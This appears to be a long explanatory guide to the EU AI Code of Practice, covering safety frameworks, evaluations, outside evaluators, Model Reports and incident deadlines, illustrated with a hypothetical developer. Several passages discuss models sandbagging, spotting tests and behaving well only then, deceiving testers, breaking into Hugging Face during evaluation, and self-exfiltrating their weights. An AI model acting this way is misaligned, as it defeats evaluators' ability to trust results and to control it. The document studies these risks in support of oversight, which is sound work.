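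In its voluntary policy, Anthropic makes promises about decision-making, such as outside review of some risk reports. Regulators can hold Anthropic to these promises only where the law requires them or where Anthropic has repeated them in its compliance framework.

### Google's single framework

Google updated its existing policy instead of writing a second one. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has *Critical Capability Levels* for capabilities that could lead to severe harm and new *Tracked Capability Levels* for those that could lead to significant harm. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels so that it can prepare a response before a model reaches a critical level.

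The GovAI commentator tentatively welcomed the single document and liked the earlier warning, but found parts of the document vague. Google doesn't explain how "significant" harm from weapons differs from "severe" harm. Google may involve outside experts "as needed", and the short section on governance doesn't identify who can block a release.

Because Google uses one framework, its staff and the public can see the same rules. This choice may partly explain the framework's vagueness, since a company has less reason to make precise promises when a regulator can enforce all of them. But Google's earlier, voluntary versions may have been just as vague, and OpenAI's separate legal document also has gaps.

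### One programme for the EU, California and New York

A company can run one risk assessment for all jurisdictions and adapt the documents for each, provided that it meets the stricter rule wherever the laws differ.

| | EU, under the Code | California, under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Size of company | Any | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the duty to publish a framework |
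| Risks | The Code's four, plus any others the company identifies | Catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage |
| Who receives the framework | The AI Office receives all of it, and the public gets a summary where necessary | The public |
| Content | Tiers, forecasts and a rule for going ahead | The company's own approach, including how it incorporates standards and best practices |

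Under these thresholds, a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP would need a Framework in the EU but not in California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but it also requires them to register with the state.

The main difference is that the Code regulates the content of the Framework, while California's SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it has published and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A company that builds its programme on the Code will have most of what California requires, but it must decide how much to publish. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to cover both the European and the Californian definitions. When OpenAI materially changes its framework, it has to inform the AI Office and publish the change, each by a different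 deadline.

### Does a separate legal document lower the standard?

If the documents are separate, the company's lawyers might put the minimum into the one that binds it and leave the ambitious promises in the one it can change freely. The GovAI commentator considers the separation unnecessary. Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies can't quietly abandon their commitments, but that protection doesn't cover a promise that appears only in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

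OpenAI's documents offer some evidence for the worry. The Preparedness Framework, as Calvin reads it, requires safeguards before development of a Critical model continues. The Frontier Governance Framework, which is the legal document, states that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. It also says that OpenAI may approve further development when the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop when it isn't. On this point it is weaker than the Preparedness Framework, and arguably weaker than Measure 4.2.

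The case for separation is that companies may promise less if every sentence can become the basis for a legal claim. For example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's policy called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage in models with high cyber risk, and the Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place. OpenAI replied that a high cyber rating alone did not trigger those safeguards, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous".

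If the Midas Project was right about the wording, OpenAI's caution in rating the model "High" also exposed it to the accusation. A company that learns from this might usefully write its legal promises more precisely, but it might instead stop giving models cautious ratings, which would be dangerous. A voluntary policy lets it try out a stricter rule without the same legal risk. The laws' definitions may also not match what a company considers most dangerous.

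In the EU, the Code limits how far the two standards can diverge. A Framework must be state of the art, and a company that follows a stricter rule in its voluntary policy has shown that the rule is feasible, so the AI Office can ask why the Framework lacks it. This works only if the AI Office reads both documents and is willing to challenge the company. Martino Lena adds that the Office has little power over the definitions companies choose, which also makes those definitions hard to compare.

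A separate legal document seems acceptable if it contains every rule that can stop a model's development, release or use. Experimental tests and more ambitious goals can stay in the voluntary policy. At Larkfield, the Vice President for the Framework could keep a list that matches each promise in the old policy to a passage in the new document, with a reason for each one left out. If a promise was left out because the company might not keep it, the board's risk committee should know before the next release.

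## How must models be evaluated, and by whom?

A Framework sets out which safeguards a company needs at each level of capability, but the company must still find out what its model can do. Under Commitments 2 and 3 of the Code, it identifies the systemic risks and analyses each one until it can estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm. Every signatory must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

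The company must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and which tools and users it will have. A risk found this way counts as systemic only if it meets the Act's definition, which requires it to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

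In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh argue that this definition is too narrow, because discrimination, false information and failures that spread between models can destabilise institutions even when the models involved are not the most advanced. One of their examples is xAI's chatbot Grok, which produced non-consensual sexual images of people at scale on X. The Code lists such images among the risks to consider, but a developer could drop that risk after concluding that weaker models can make them too. The Code doesn't allow this for its four specified risks.

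### Cyber offence from start to finish

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by making them much easier for people with little skill to carry out. Larkfield has to turn this risk into one or more scenarios. In one, a small criminal gang uses Larkfield's coding agent to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom.

Before testing anything, Larkfield gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model. It might search incident databases for similar attacks, check what competitors' models can do and interview people who defend hospitals. It must then use what it learns to design the tests. If most of these attacks begin with a stolen password, a test that covers only software flaws would miss the most common way attackers get in.

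Larkfield next evaluates the model. It could have the agent attack a simulated hospital network, hire experts to try to misuse the agent, or run a *human uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that testers can find abilities nobody thought to look for.

In *risk modelling*, Larkfield works out the steps by which the scenario could lead to harm and uses the results in its estimate. Suppose its analysts expect 200 gangs a year to try such an attack with the model. They think 10% will get past the safeguards, and that the model raises those gangs' chance of success from 1% to 5%. This gives 200 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.8 additional successful attacks a year. If each causes €20 million in damage, the expected harm is €16 million a year.

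The calculation is most useful for showing which assumptions matter. If the model raised the chance of success to 10% instead of 5%, the expected harm would be €36 million. If half the gangs got past the safeguards instead of a tenth, it would be €80 million. Larkfield should therefore put more effort into testing its filters than into refining the hacking score. But expected harm is an average and doesn't show how bad a rare disaster could be, so Larkfield should assess an attack on a power grid in a separate scenario.

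The Code allows a company to express its estimate in words instead of numbers, either as a single term such as "moderate" or as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact". Using words is more honest when the inputs are mostly guesses, but it makes the estimate harder to challenge and to compare with another company's.

After release, Larkfield has to keep monitoring the model, including in its own products. It can collect reports from users, pay people who find flaws, search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, and analyse usage logs while protecting privacy. If the logs show that far more than a tenth of malicious users get past the filters, the €16 million estimate is out of date.

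### Quick checks and the full assessment

Larkfield doesn't have to repeat the full assessment after every training run. Between assessments, it can rely on monitoring, incident data and the quick tests at the trigger points in its Framework. If the results are worrying, it must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

A company must complete a full assessment before releasing a model, and repeat it whenever something has seriously weakened the case for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it must also repeat the assessment every six months, with some exceptions. If the case is weakened by a change Larkfield makes, such as letting its coding agent browse the web, Larkfield must finish the new assessment before customers get the new version. It can reuse any parts that still hold. Web access probably makes the cyber analysis obsolete, but not the work on radiological weapons.

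### What makes an evaluation good enough

Appendix 3 sets the standard for the evaluations in a full assessment. They must have three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The testers make enough attempts, keep the test questions out of the training data and read the transcripts for errors.
- *External validity* means that the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
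- *Reproducibility* means that others get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions.

A test on a simulated hospital network could give Larkfield the same accurate score every time and still lack external validity, because real hospitals have undocumented equipment and staff who notice intruders.

The testers must also draw out the model's full capability, which the Code calls *elicitation*. A model often does much better with more time to reason, better tools or some extra training. The testers must at least match what the attackers in the scenario could get out of the model, and give it the tools that customers will probably connect. If the gang would spend €50,000 on computing to attack one hospital, Larkfield learns little from a test that spends only €100. They must also minimise the risk of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

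Where the release decision depends on safeguards, the company has to test those too, including against people who try to defeat them.

Samwald and colleagues write that the evaluation team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, three years of relevant work or having designed a widely used test. They also call for enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to fix bugs that would artificially lower the scores, and enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods.

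Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal signals, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise, they may measure how often the model refuses to help with an attack rather than whether it is able to help.

Testers who look only at a model's answers can miss rare but dangerous ones. If a model produces working attack code once in 1,000 attempts on average, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing any (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61), while a criminal who automates 10,000 attempts can expect about ten successes. A tester who can also see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token may be able to estimate how likely the dangerous answer is without having to sample it.

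### What the popular benchmarks covered in 2025

Developers already report scores on public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well those benchmarks cover the risks in the Code. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias) and Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions written by experts). They then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each question with the capabilities and tendencies from the Code that the question tests, and grouped the labels under the four listed risks.

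| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most directly relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0, on evading oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

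The 88.2% for manipulation is misleading. Most of it comes from questions labelled as tests of hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and under those labels, a wrong answer in an ordinary exam counts as a hallucination. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Similarly, most of the 844 questions under loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories.

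The low figures are also less exact than they look. The language model's labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions (0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect). But a sample that small probably contained none of the 31 hacking questions, so it can't show how many hacking questions the language model missed. The count of 115,700 questions for MMLU also seems to include training material distributed with the benchmark, since the test itself has only about 14,000.

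The study's main limitation is that none of its six benchmarks is a dedicated test of dangerous capabilities. The researchers found in their survey that OpenAI and Anthropic were using tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but left these tests out of the analysis. The study therefore shows that a company could not have met the Code in August 2025 with general benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that developers weren't testing for weapons or hacking.

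### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to its own staff, a signatory must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk before release. The Code makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It makes another for a signatory that searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. That signatory must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

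Larkfield would have to start well ahead, because a call for evaluators and the evaluation itself, at 20 business days each, take eight weeks before adding time for contracts or for acting on the results. The search may also fail through no fault of Larkfield's, since qualified assessors are still scarce, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. But a company could also discourage applicants by offering poor terms, so the AI Office would need to check the terms offered.

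Outside evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information, time and other resources, by the same standards as internal teams. "Adequate" and "appropriate" leave room for argument. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels:

| Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
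|---|---|---|
| *Black-box*: evaluators put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| *Grey-box*: they can also see token probabilities and some internal signals, and train the model further on their own data | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | A significant jump in capability |
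| *White-box*: they have full access to the model's internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

They believe these levels correspond to the three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate": best practice, the state of the art, and methods that go beyond it. If so, black-box access will rarely be enough for a new flagship model, because Appendix 3 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation.

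Outside evaluators have had less time with some models than the twenty days the Code gives as an example. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4 predates the Code, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after signing it. Because twenty days is only an example, a week doesn't automatically breach the Code, but Anthropic would have to explain why a week was enough. Longer tests have a drawback, since the developer may keep changing the model during testing and the evaluators may test a different version from the one customers get.

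### How independent the evaluators are

Under the Code, an independent evaluator does not depend on the company financially, operationally or in its management, and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The evaluators' contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help ensure this.

In practice, developers choose the evaluators and often pay them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A fee doesn't necessarily make an evaluator dependent on the developer. A firm as large as Accenture can afford to lose one client, though a small non-profit might not survive losing its only funder. The Code doesn't specify how much a developer can pay an evaluator before the evaluator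 no longer counts as independent.

Evaluators also depend on developers for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may avoid findings that could lose them the chance to test the next model. A charity that takes no money from developers faces the same pressure. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a few companies.

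Some of those companies have recently offered evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators with access like that of employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work with such access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but argues that the arrangement gives them less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

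*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends settling evaluators' access rights before the review begins, so that a developer can't restrict access once evaluators start to follow up a worrying finding. Security rules are necessary, but rules that limit evaluators to a fixed list of systems can prevent the open-ended testing that the Code asks for.

Publication has been the hardest point. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes an agreement with METR under which Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set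 in advance, and METR may comment publicly on whether those redactions are justified.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they rested on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning for themselves.

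### Access and protection after release

Outside testing continues once a model is on the market. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chains of thought, where they exist. The company must publish its criteria for selecting applicants, and it may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission.

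The company also promises not to retaliate against evaluators for their tests or what they publish, either by suing them or by cutting off their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The procedure can delay publication for at most 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, such as when publishing would increase the systemic risk.

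*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a complaint that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour". The Code responds with a safe harbour of its own, but it seems to be written for evaluators whom the company has admitted. A student who finds a flaw in the public chatbot uninvited would have a weaker claim to protection. Because the Code is voluntary, even an admitted evaluator would be wise to get the protection written into a contract.

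### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Developers release many small or slightly changed models, and a full outside evaluation of each would take up the time of scarce testers. The Code therefore lets a company compare a new model with a *safe reference model*. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, or have passed a full assessment that found its risks acceptable and had a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The company must also have no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and must know the model well, which usually means having built it.

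The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, state-of-the-art light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
3. The company knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The comparison applies separately to each risk. If Larkfield's new budget model is no better than its predecessor at hacking and biology but is more persuasive, Larkfield does not need outside evaluators for cyber offence or biological weapons, but it does for manipulation. If the reference model later loses its status, Larkfield has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

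*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the exemption as broad and as one reason the Code focuses on the frontier. That seems a sensible use of limited expertise, but the exemption has two weak points. Models from before July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody assessed them to the Code's standard. The comparison also relies heavily on light benchmarks, the tests a model can most easily pass without revealing everything it can do. Kalkar and colleagues are stricter and want evaluators to review their findings for every updated version.

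### What a compliant evaluation can establish

If Larkfield's agent breaks into the simulated hospital, the test shows that the model has that ability, at least under those conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have given the agent poor tools or too little time, or the model may have held back. A capability test therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and the safety margin in the Framework has to cover any ability the test missed.

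Testing how a model tends to behave is even harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Charnock and colleagues recall that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown little deception, but it was unclear whether it was honest or knew it was being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming. Testers must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise that risk, though no known technique removes it.

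Reading the chain of thought reveals that a model has detected a possible test only if the model writes this down, and models can solve some problems without writing out their reasoning. Larkfield could also look for signs of test awareness in the model's internal signals, train a copy to perform as well as it can, or compare the model's behaviour in tests and with real users. The case is stronger if these methods agree, but it is still a judgement based on incomplete evidence.

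Outside reviewers can at least check whether a company's conclusions go further than its evidence. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though the review did not find that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

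More realistic tests would give better evidence, but they are more dangerous because they give a capable model working tools, long run times and few safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were being evaluated when they did so. If Larkfield isolates its tests more strictly, it reduces that danger but makes the tests less like the conditions in which customers and criminals will use the model.

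## What must be written down for the regulator, and by when?

Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a signatory must create a Model Report before placing a model on the market, setting out its evaluation results and its judgement about what they mean. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the report's contents into five parts: a description of the model, the reasons for releasing it, the evidence, outside reports, and developments that could change the risks more widely.

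### Inside the Model Report

The description covers the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the company trained it, and how it differs from the company's other models. It also explains how people use the model, including any use by the company's own researchers to build, oversee or test other models. The company adds the principles it wants the model to follow, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which is the text the model receives before a user's first message.

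The company must also describe every version on the market or in use and explain how their risks and safeguards differ. The riskiest version may not be the one the public sees. Some developers run trusted-access programmes for vetted customers, such as the one for cyber defenders described in OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026). According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026), evaluations of biological risk have paid less consistent attention to such programmes than to ordinary releases. If Larkfield sells security firms a version with weaker hacking filters, its report must cover that version too.

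The company then justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, including its safety margins, and describes how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Larkfield estimated an expected harm of €16 million a year from attacks on hospitals, assuming that a tenth of criminal gangs would get past its safeguards. It might write that its justification fails if monitoring shows that more than a fifth do, since the expected harm would then exceed €32 million a year.

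The company has to update the report once a listed condition comes true, so it has a reason to choose vague conditions. A condition such as "if misuse increases significantly" commits Larkfield to very little, while a numerical threshold it can check against its usage logs is hard to ignore. The AI Office sees the list at release and can ask for more precise wording.

The evidence takes up the most space. The company explains how it identified and modelled each risk, and compares how large the risk is with safeguards in place and when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. It must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, the scoring method and, where possible, human scores for comparison. It also describes the access and resources testers had, so the AI Office can see, for example, whether they had five or twenty days for testing.

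For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are enough to reveal a test that often goes wrong, but they are nearly useless for finding rare behaviour. If a broken tool spoiled 40% of the runs, at least one of the five samples would show it 92% of the time (1 − 0.6^5). If a model tries to deceive its testers in 2% of runs, five samples would include an example only about 10% of the time, and the AI Office would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the company must volunteer any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the AI Office depends on the company to recognise such a run.

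The company also describes its safeguards, how they withstand attack and where they fall short. One such shortcoming, according to the Code, is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of it harder to identify. For security, the company states in the report which attackers it wants to stop and how its measures do so.

The evidence ends with the company's plans for the next six months, which cover the techniques it intends to use to develop the model further, how future models may differ, and which new safeguards it will add.

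The company includes any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If no outsider tested the model, the company must show that one of the Code's exceptions applied.

The last part covers developments that matter beyond a single model, such as a new way to improve capabilities, a more efficient architecture, or a chain of thought that humans find harder to read. A company may also have to report a better method for training across many separate sites, which could make large training runs harder for governments to notice.

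Samwald and colleagues prescribe what reports should contain but not a common format for them. GovAI finds that companies' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and it recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biological work. Without a standard format, the AI Office might not be able to tell from two complete reports which model is more dangerous.

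### What the public gets to read

The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws that bind the company require them. Under Measure 10.2, the company publishes a summary only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers also publish system cards, and the report, summary and system card can describe the same tests in very different levels of detail.

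| | Model Report | Public summary | System card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads it | The AI Office | Everyone | Everyone |
| Why it exists | Commitment 7 | Commitment 10, where necessary | The developer's own practice |
| Test results | All relevant results, with random samples | A high-level description | Whatever the developer chooses |
| Weaknesses of safeguards | Required | The company may remove details that would help attackers | Whatever the developer chooses |
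| Plans for the next six months | Required | The company may remove sensitive commercial information | Whatever the developer chooses |
| When it is due | By release | No date in the Code | Usually at release |

The removals reflect what *Frontier AI Auditing* calls the transparency-security trade-off. An account of which rewordings defeat Larkfield's hacking filter would help the AI Office judge the filter, but it would also help a criminal. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but it doesn't justify withholding why the company accepted the risk. However, Measure 10.2 doesn't expressly require the summary to include that explanation. The company also makes the first decision on whether a summary is necessary, and it needs none for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

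A good system card can serve as the public summary, and the company can reuse much of it in the Model Report. The card alone is unlikely to be enough for the AI Office, because the report must also include random samples, the conditions under which the justification fails, and future plans, which system cards needn't contain. CSET judged that the safety chapter set a standard far beyond industry practice at the time, and these additions are examples.

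OpenAI documents its assessments in a Model Report and publishes details in system cards or other reports when a model launches. Its framework equates the Model Report with the "transparency report" under California law. But California requires developers to publish transparency reports, so OpenAI presumably needs a confidential version for the AI Office and a shorter public one.

### Records kept for inspection

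Some documents stay inside the company until the AI Office asks for them. Measure 10.1 requires detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures. The company must keep them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market.

The company must also keep track of its processes, its key decisions, and its reasons for relying on a particular method as best practice or state of the art. The ten-year rule comes before this second list in the text, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the list. Larkfield would be wise to assume that it does, because an old test result is hard to interpret if nobody remembers why the test was chosen.

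Larkfield can leave these records in different places and compile them on request. This saves work now, but may fail in year eight, when the engineers have left and the company has changed its messaging software. A short decision log, with links to the evidence and copies of anything likely to disappear, would prevent most of these problems.

Every provider must also produce the documents required by Article 53, subject to the open-source exemption. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) gives signatories a Model Documentation Form that shows who may see each item. For example, the AI Office can ask for the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range. The provider must give those companies their items without waiting for a request and answer necessary follow-up questions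 within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. It must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. The provider also needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Both should be ready at launch, along with the model documentation.

### A release calendar

Suppose Larkfield notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 that a model will cross the compute threshold, and plans to launch it on 1 June. It is Larkfield's first model with systemic risk and one of its most capable.

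| Date | What Larkfield must have done | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2027 | Confirmed its Framework | Four weeks after the notice |
| 5 April | Given the AI Office the Framework | Five business days after confirmation |
| 1 June | Finished the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and delivered the Model Report | Launch |
| 22 June | Delivered the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts an interim one at launch | 15 business days after launch |
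| 1 December | Delivered an updated Model Report, unless an exception applies | Six months after launch |
| 1 June 2028 | Assessed its Framework | Twelve months after launch |
| 1 June 2037 | Kept the records up to this date | Ten years after launch |

The Framework must also be ready two weeks before launch, which in this case means by 18 May. This deadline matters only if the launch comes less than six weeks after the notice.

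A document is "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. In this calendar, 29 March is Easter Monday, so Larkfield should get its approvals before the holiday weekend, and the five business days then run from that earlier date. For most updates to a Model Report, the only deadline before confirmation is "a reasonable amount of time", so a finished draft could wait weeks for a signature before the five days begin. Larkfield can prevent this by setting a time limit for approvals in the Framework.

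The interim report must contain the reasons for proceeding and the part on wider developments, but it need not include the test results. The AI Office could have Larkfield's reasons for three weeks, with the model already on sale, before it sees the test results. Larkfield must still finish the assessment before launch, so it gets no extra time for testing. The Code describes no procedure for finding out whether the AI Office will accept an interim report. Larkfield should ask well before 1 June, because a refusal on launch day would leave it without the report it owes.

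#### Is three months enough?

The deadlines leave Larkfield little time for the work. Suppose its training run takes 65 days, as in the 16,000-chip example, and starts on 15 February, two weeks before the notice. The run ends on 21 April, which leaves at most 28 working days before the launch. If the evaluations take 20 of them, Larkfield has at most eight left for further training, safeguards, the release decision and the report.

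Larkfield can save time by testing unfinished versions and writing the description during training. The public call for outside evaluators also has to run during training. A call of 20 business days must open by 6 April to close before testing starts on 4 May, and even that leaves no time to arrange contracts. Even with this early work, one bad result would probably delay the launch, because Larkfield would have to add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

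#### Who supplies each part

The Code doesn't specify who writes the Model Report. Larkfield could divide the work along the lines of its existing responsibilities:

| Part | Who supplies it | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Description and versions | Managers for training, the chatbot and the coding agent | A product team adds a version after testing has begun |
| Reasons for proceeding | The Heads of Research and Product make the case, and the Vice President for the Framework supplies the risk estimates | They disagree, and the Framework doesn't settle who decides |
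| Test results and samples | The Vice President's testing team | Bugs force the team to repeat long runs |
| Safeguards and their limits | Product managers and security staff | Staff hesitate to put weaknesses in writing |
| Outside reports | The evaluators, through the compliance officer | A contract prevents Larkfield from sharing the report |
| Future plans and wider developments | The Head of Research | Research staff fear that their methods will leak |
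| Final check and delivery | The compliance officer | An approver is away, or the risk committee doesn't meet until July |

The compliance officer can arrange the contracts and meeting dates months ahead, but doesn't have the authority to resolve a disagreement about whether the risk is acceptable. The report should therefore describe how Larkfield made that decision, including any serious objection from the Vice President.

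### Which changes need a new report first

Whenever something weakens the case for accepting the risks enough to require a new full assessment, Larkfield must also update its Model Report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the update too must be ready before customers get the change. Examples of such changes include:

- further training that makes the model much better at hacking;
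- new tools, such as permission to run commands on a customer's servers;
- much more computing power for each task, which lets the model reason for longer;
- weaker safeguards for some group of users, if this materially raises the risk.

An increase in computing power is easy to miss because an engineer can make it by changing a setting, without retraining anything. The product team may not think of this as a new version, so Larkfield's release process needs to flag changes to such settings as well as new model files.

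Other grounds for an update arise outside the company's control. Customers may start using the model in a materially different way, a similar model may be involved in a near miss, or researchers may publish a better test that makes the old results look too low. Larkfield has a reasonable time to update the report after it learns of the problem. CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes a July 2026 meeting where the AI Office and the signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement tests before release. A company that doesn't collect such information will learn of these grounds late.

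A bug fix or a new menu normally doesn't require an update to the Model Report, but small improvements to the model can add up. Suppose the model solves 20% of Larkfield's hacking challenges at launch, and each of the next eight updates adds two percentage points. No single update looks material, but together they raise the score to 36%, above the 35% at which Larkfield has decided to apply stronger safeguards. Larkfield should therefore compare each new version with the one in its last Model Report rather than with the previous version.

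For a company's most capable models, the six-month update limits how long such drift can go unreported. If Larkfield needs another 20 business days of testing for the update, it must start by 3 November to deliver on 1 December.

The Code waives the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use have not changed since the last report. OpenAI's public framework words this exception more generously. It says an update is unnecessary if capabilities have not "materially" changed, and it doesn't mention tendencies or conditions of use. OpenAI could defend its reading with the Code's principle that documentation should be proportionate to the risk. Read literally, though, the Code would require an update after a modest improvement in capabilities that OpenAI's wording would exempt.

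A company may also skip the update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the current model is similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. Larkfield could rely on the first exception if it planned its next flagship for 20 December 2027. The Code doesn't specify what happens if that launch is delayed to February. By then the latest report the AI Office had on the current model would be eight months old, so Larkfield should send the update as soon as it knows about the delay.

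## When must an incident be reported, and how does a company prepare for it?

The Code gives a company between two and 15 days after an incident to send the AI Office a first report. The company can't schedule this deadline in advance, as it can most of those for its Framework and Model Report, which depend on the launch date it chooses.

### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists the harms that make an incident serious, but lawmakers wrote the list for AI systems rather than models. The European Commission applies the same list to general-purpose models in its FAQ on the Act. Commitment 9 of the Code by Samwald and colleagues adds cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for reporting each kind of event.

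| Event | Listed in Article 3(49)? | First report due under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights | No | 5 days |
| Death of a person | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

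Exfiltration means that someone moves the weights out of secure storage. In *self-exfiltration*, the model does this itself.

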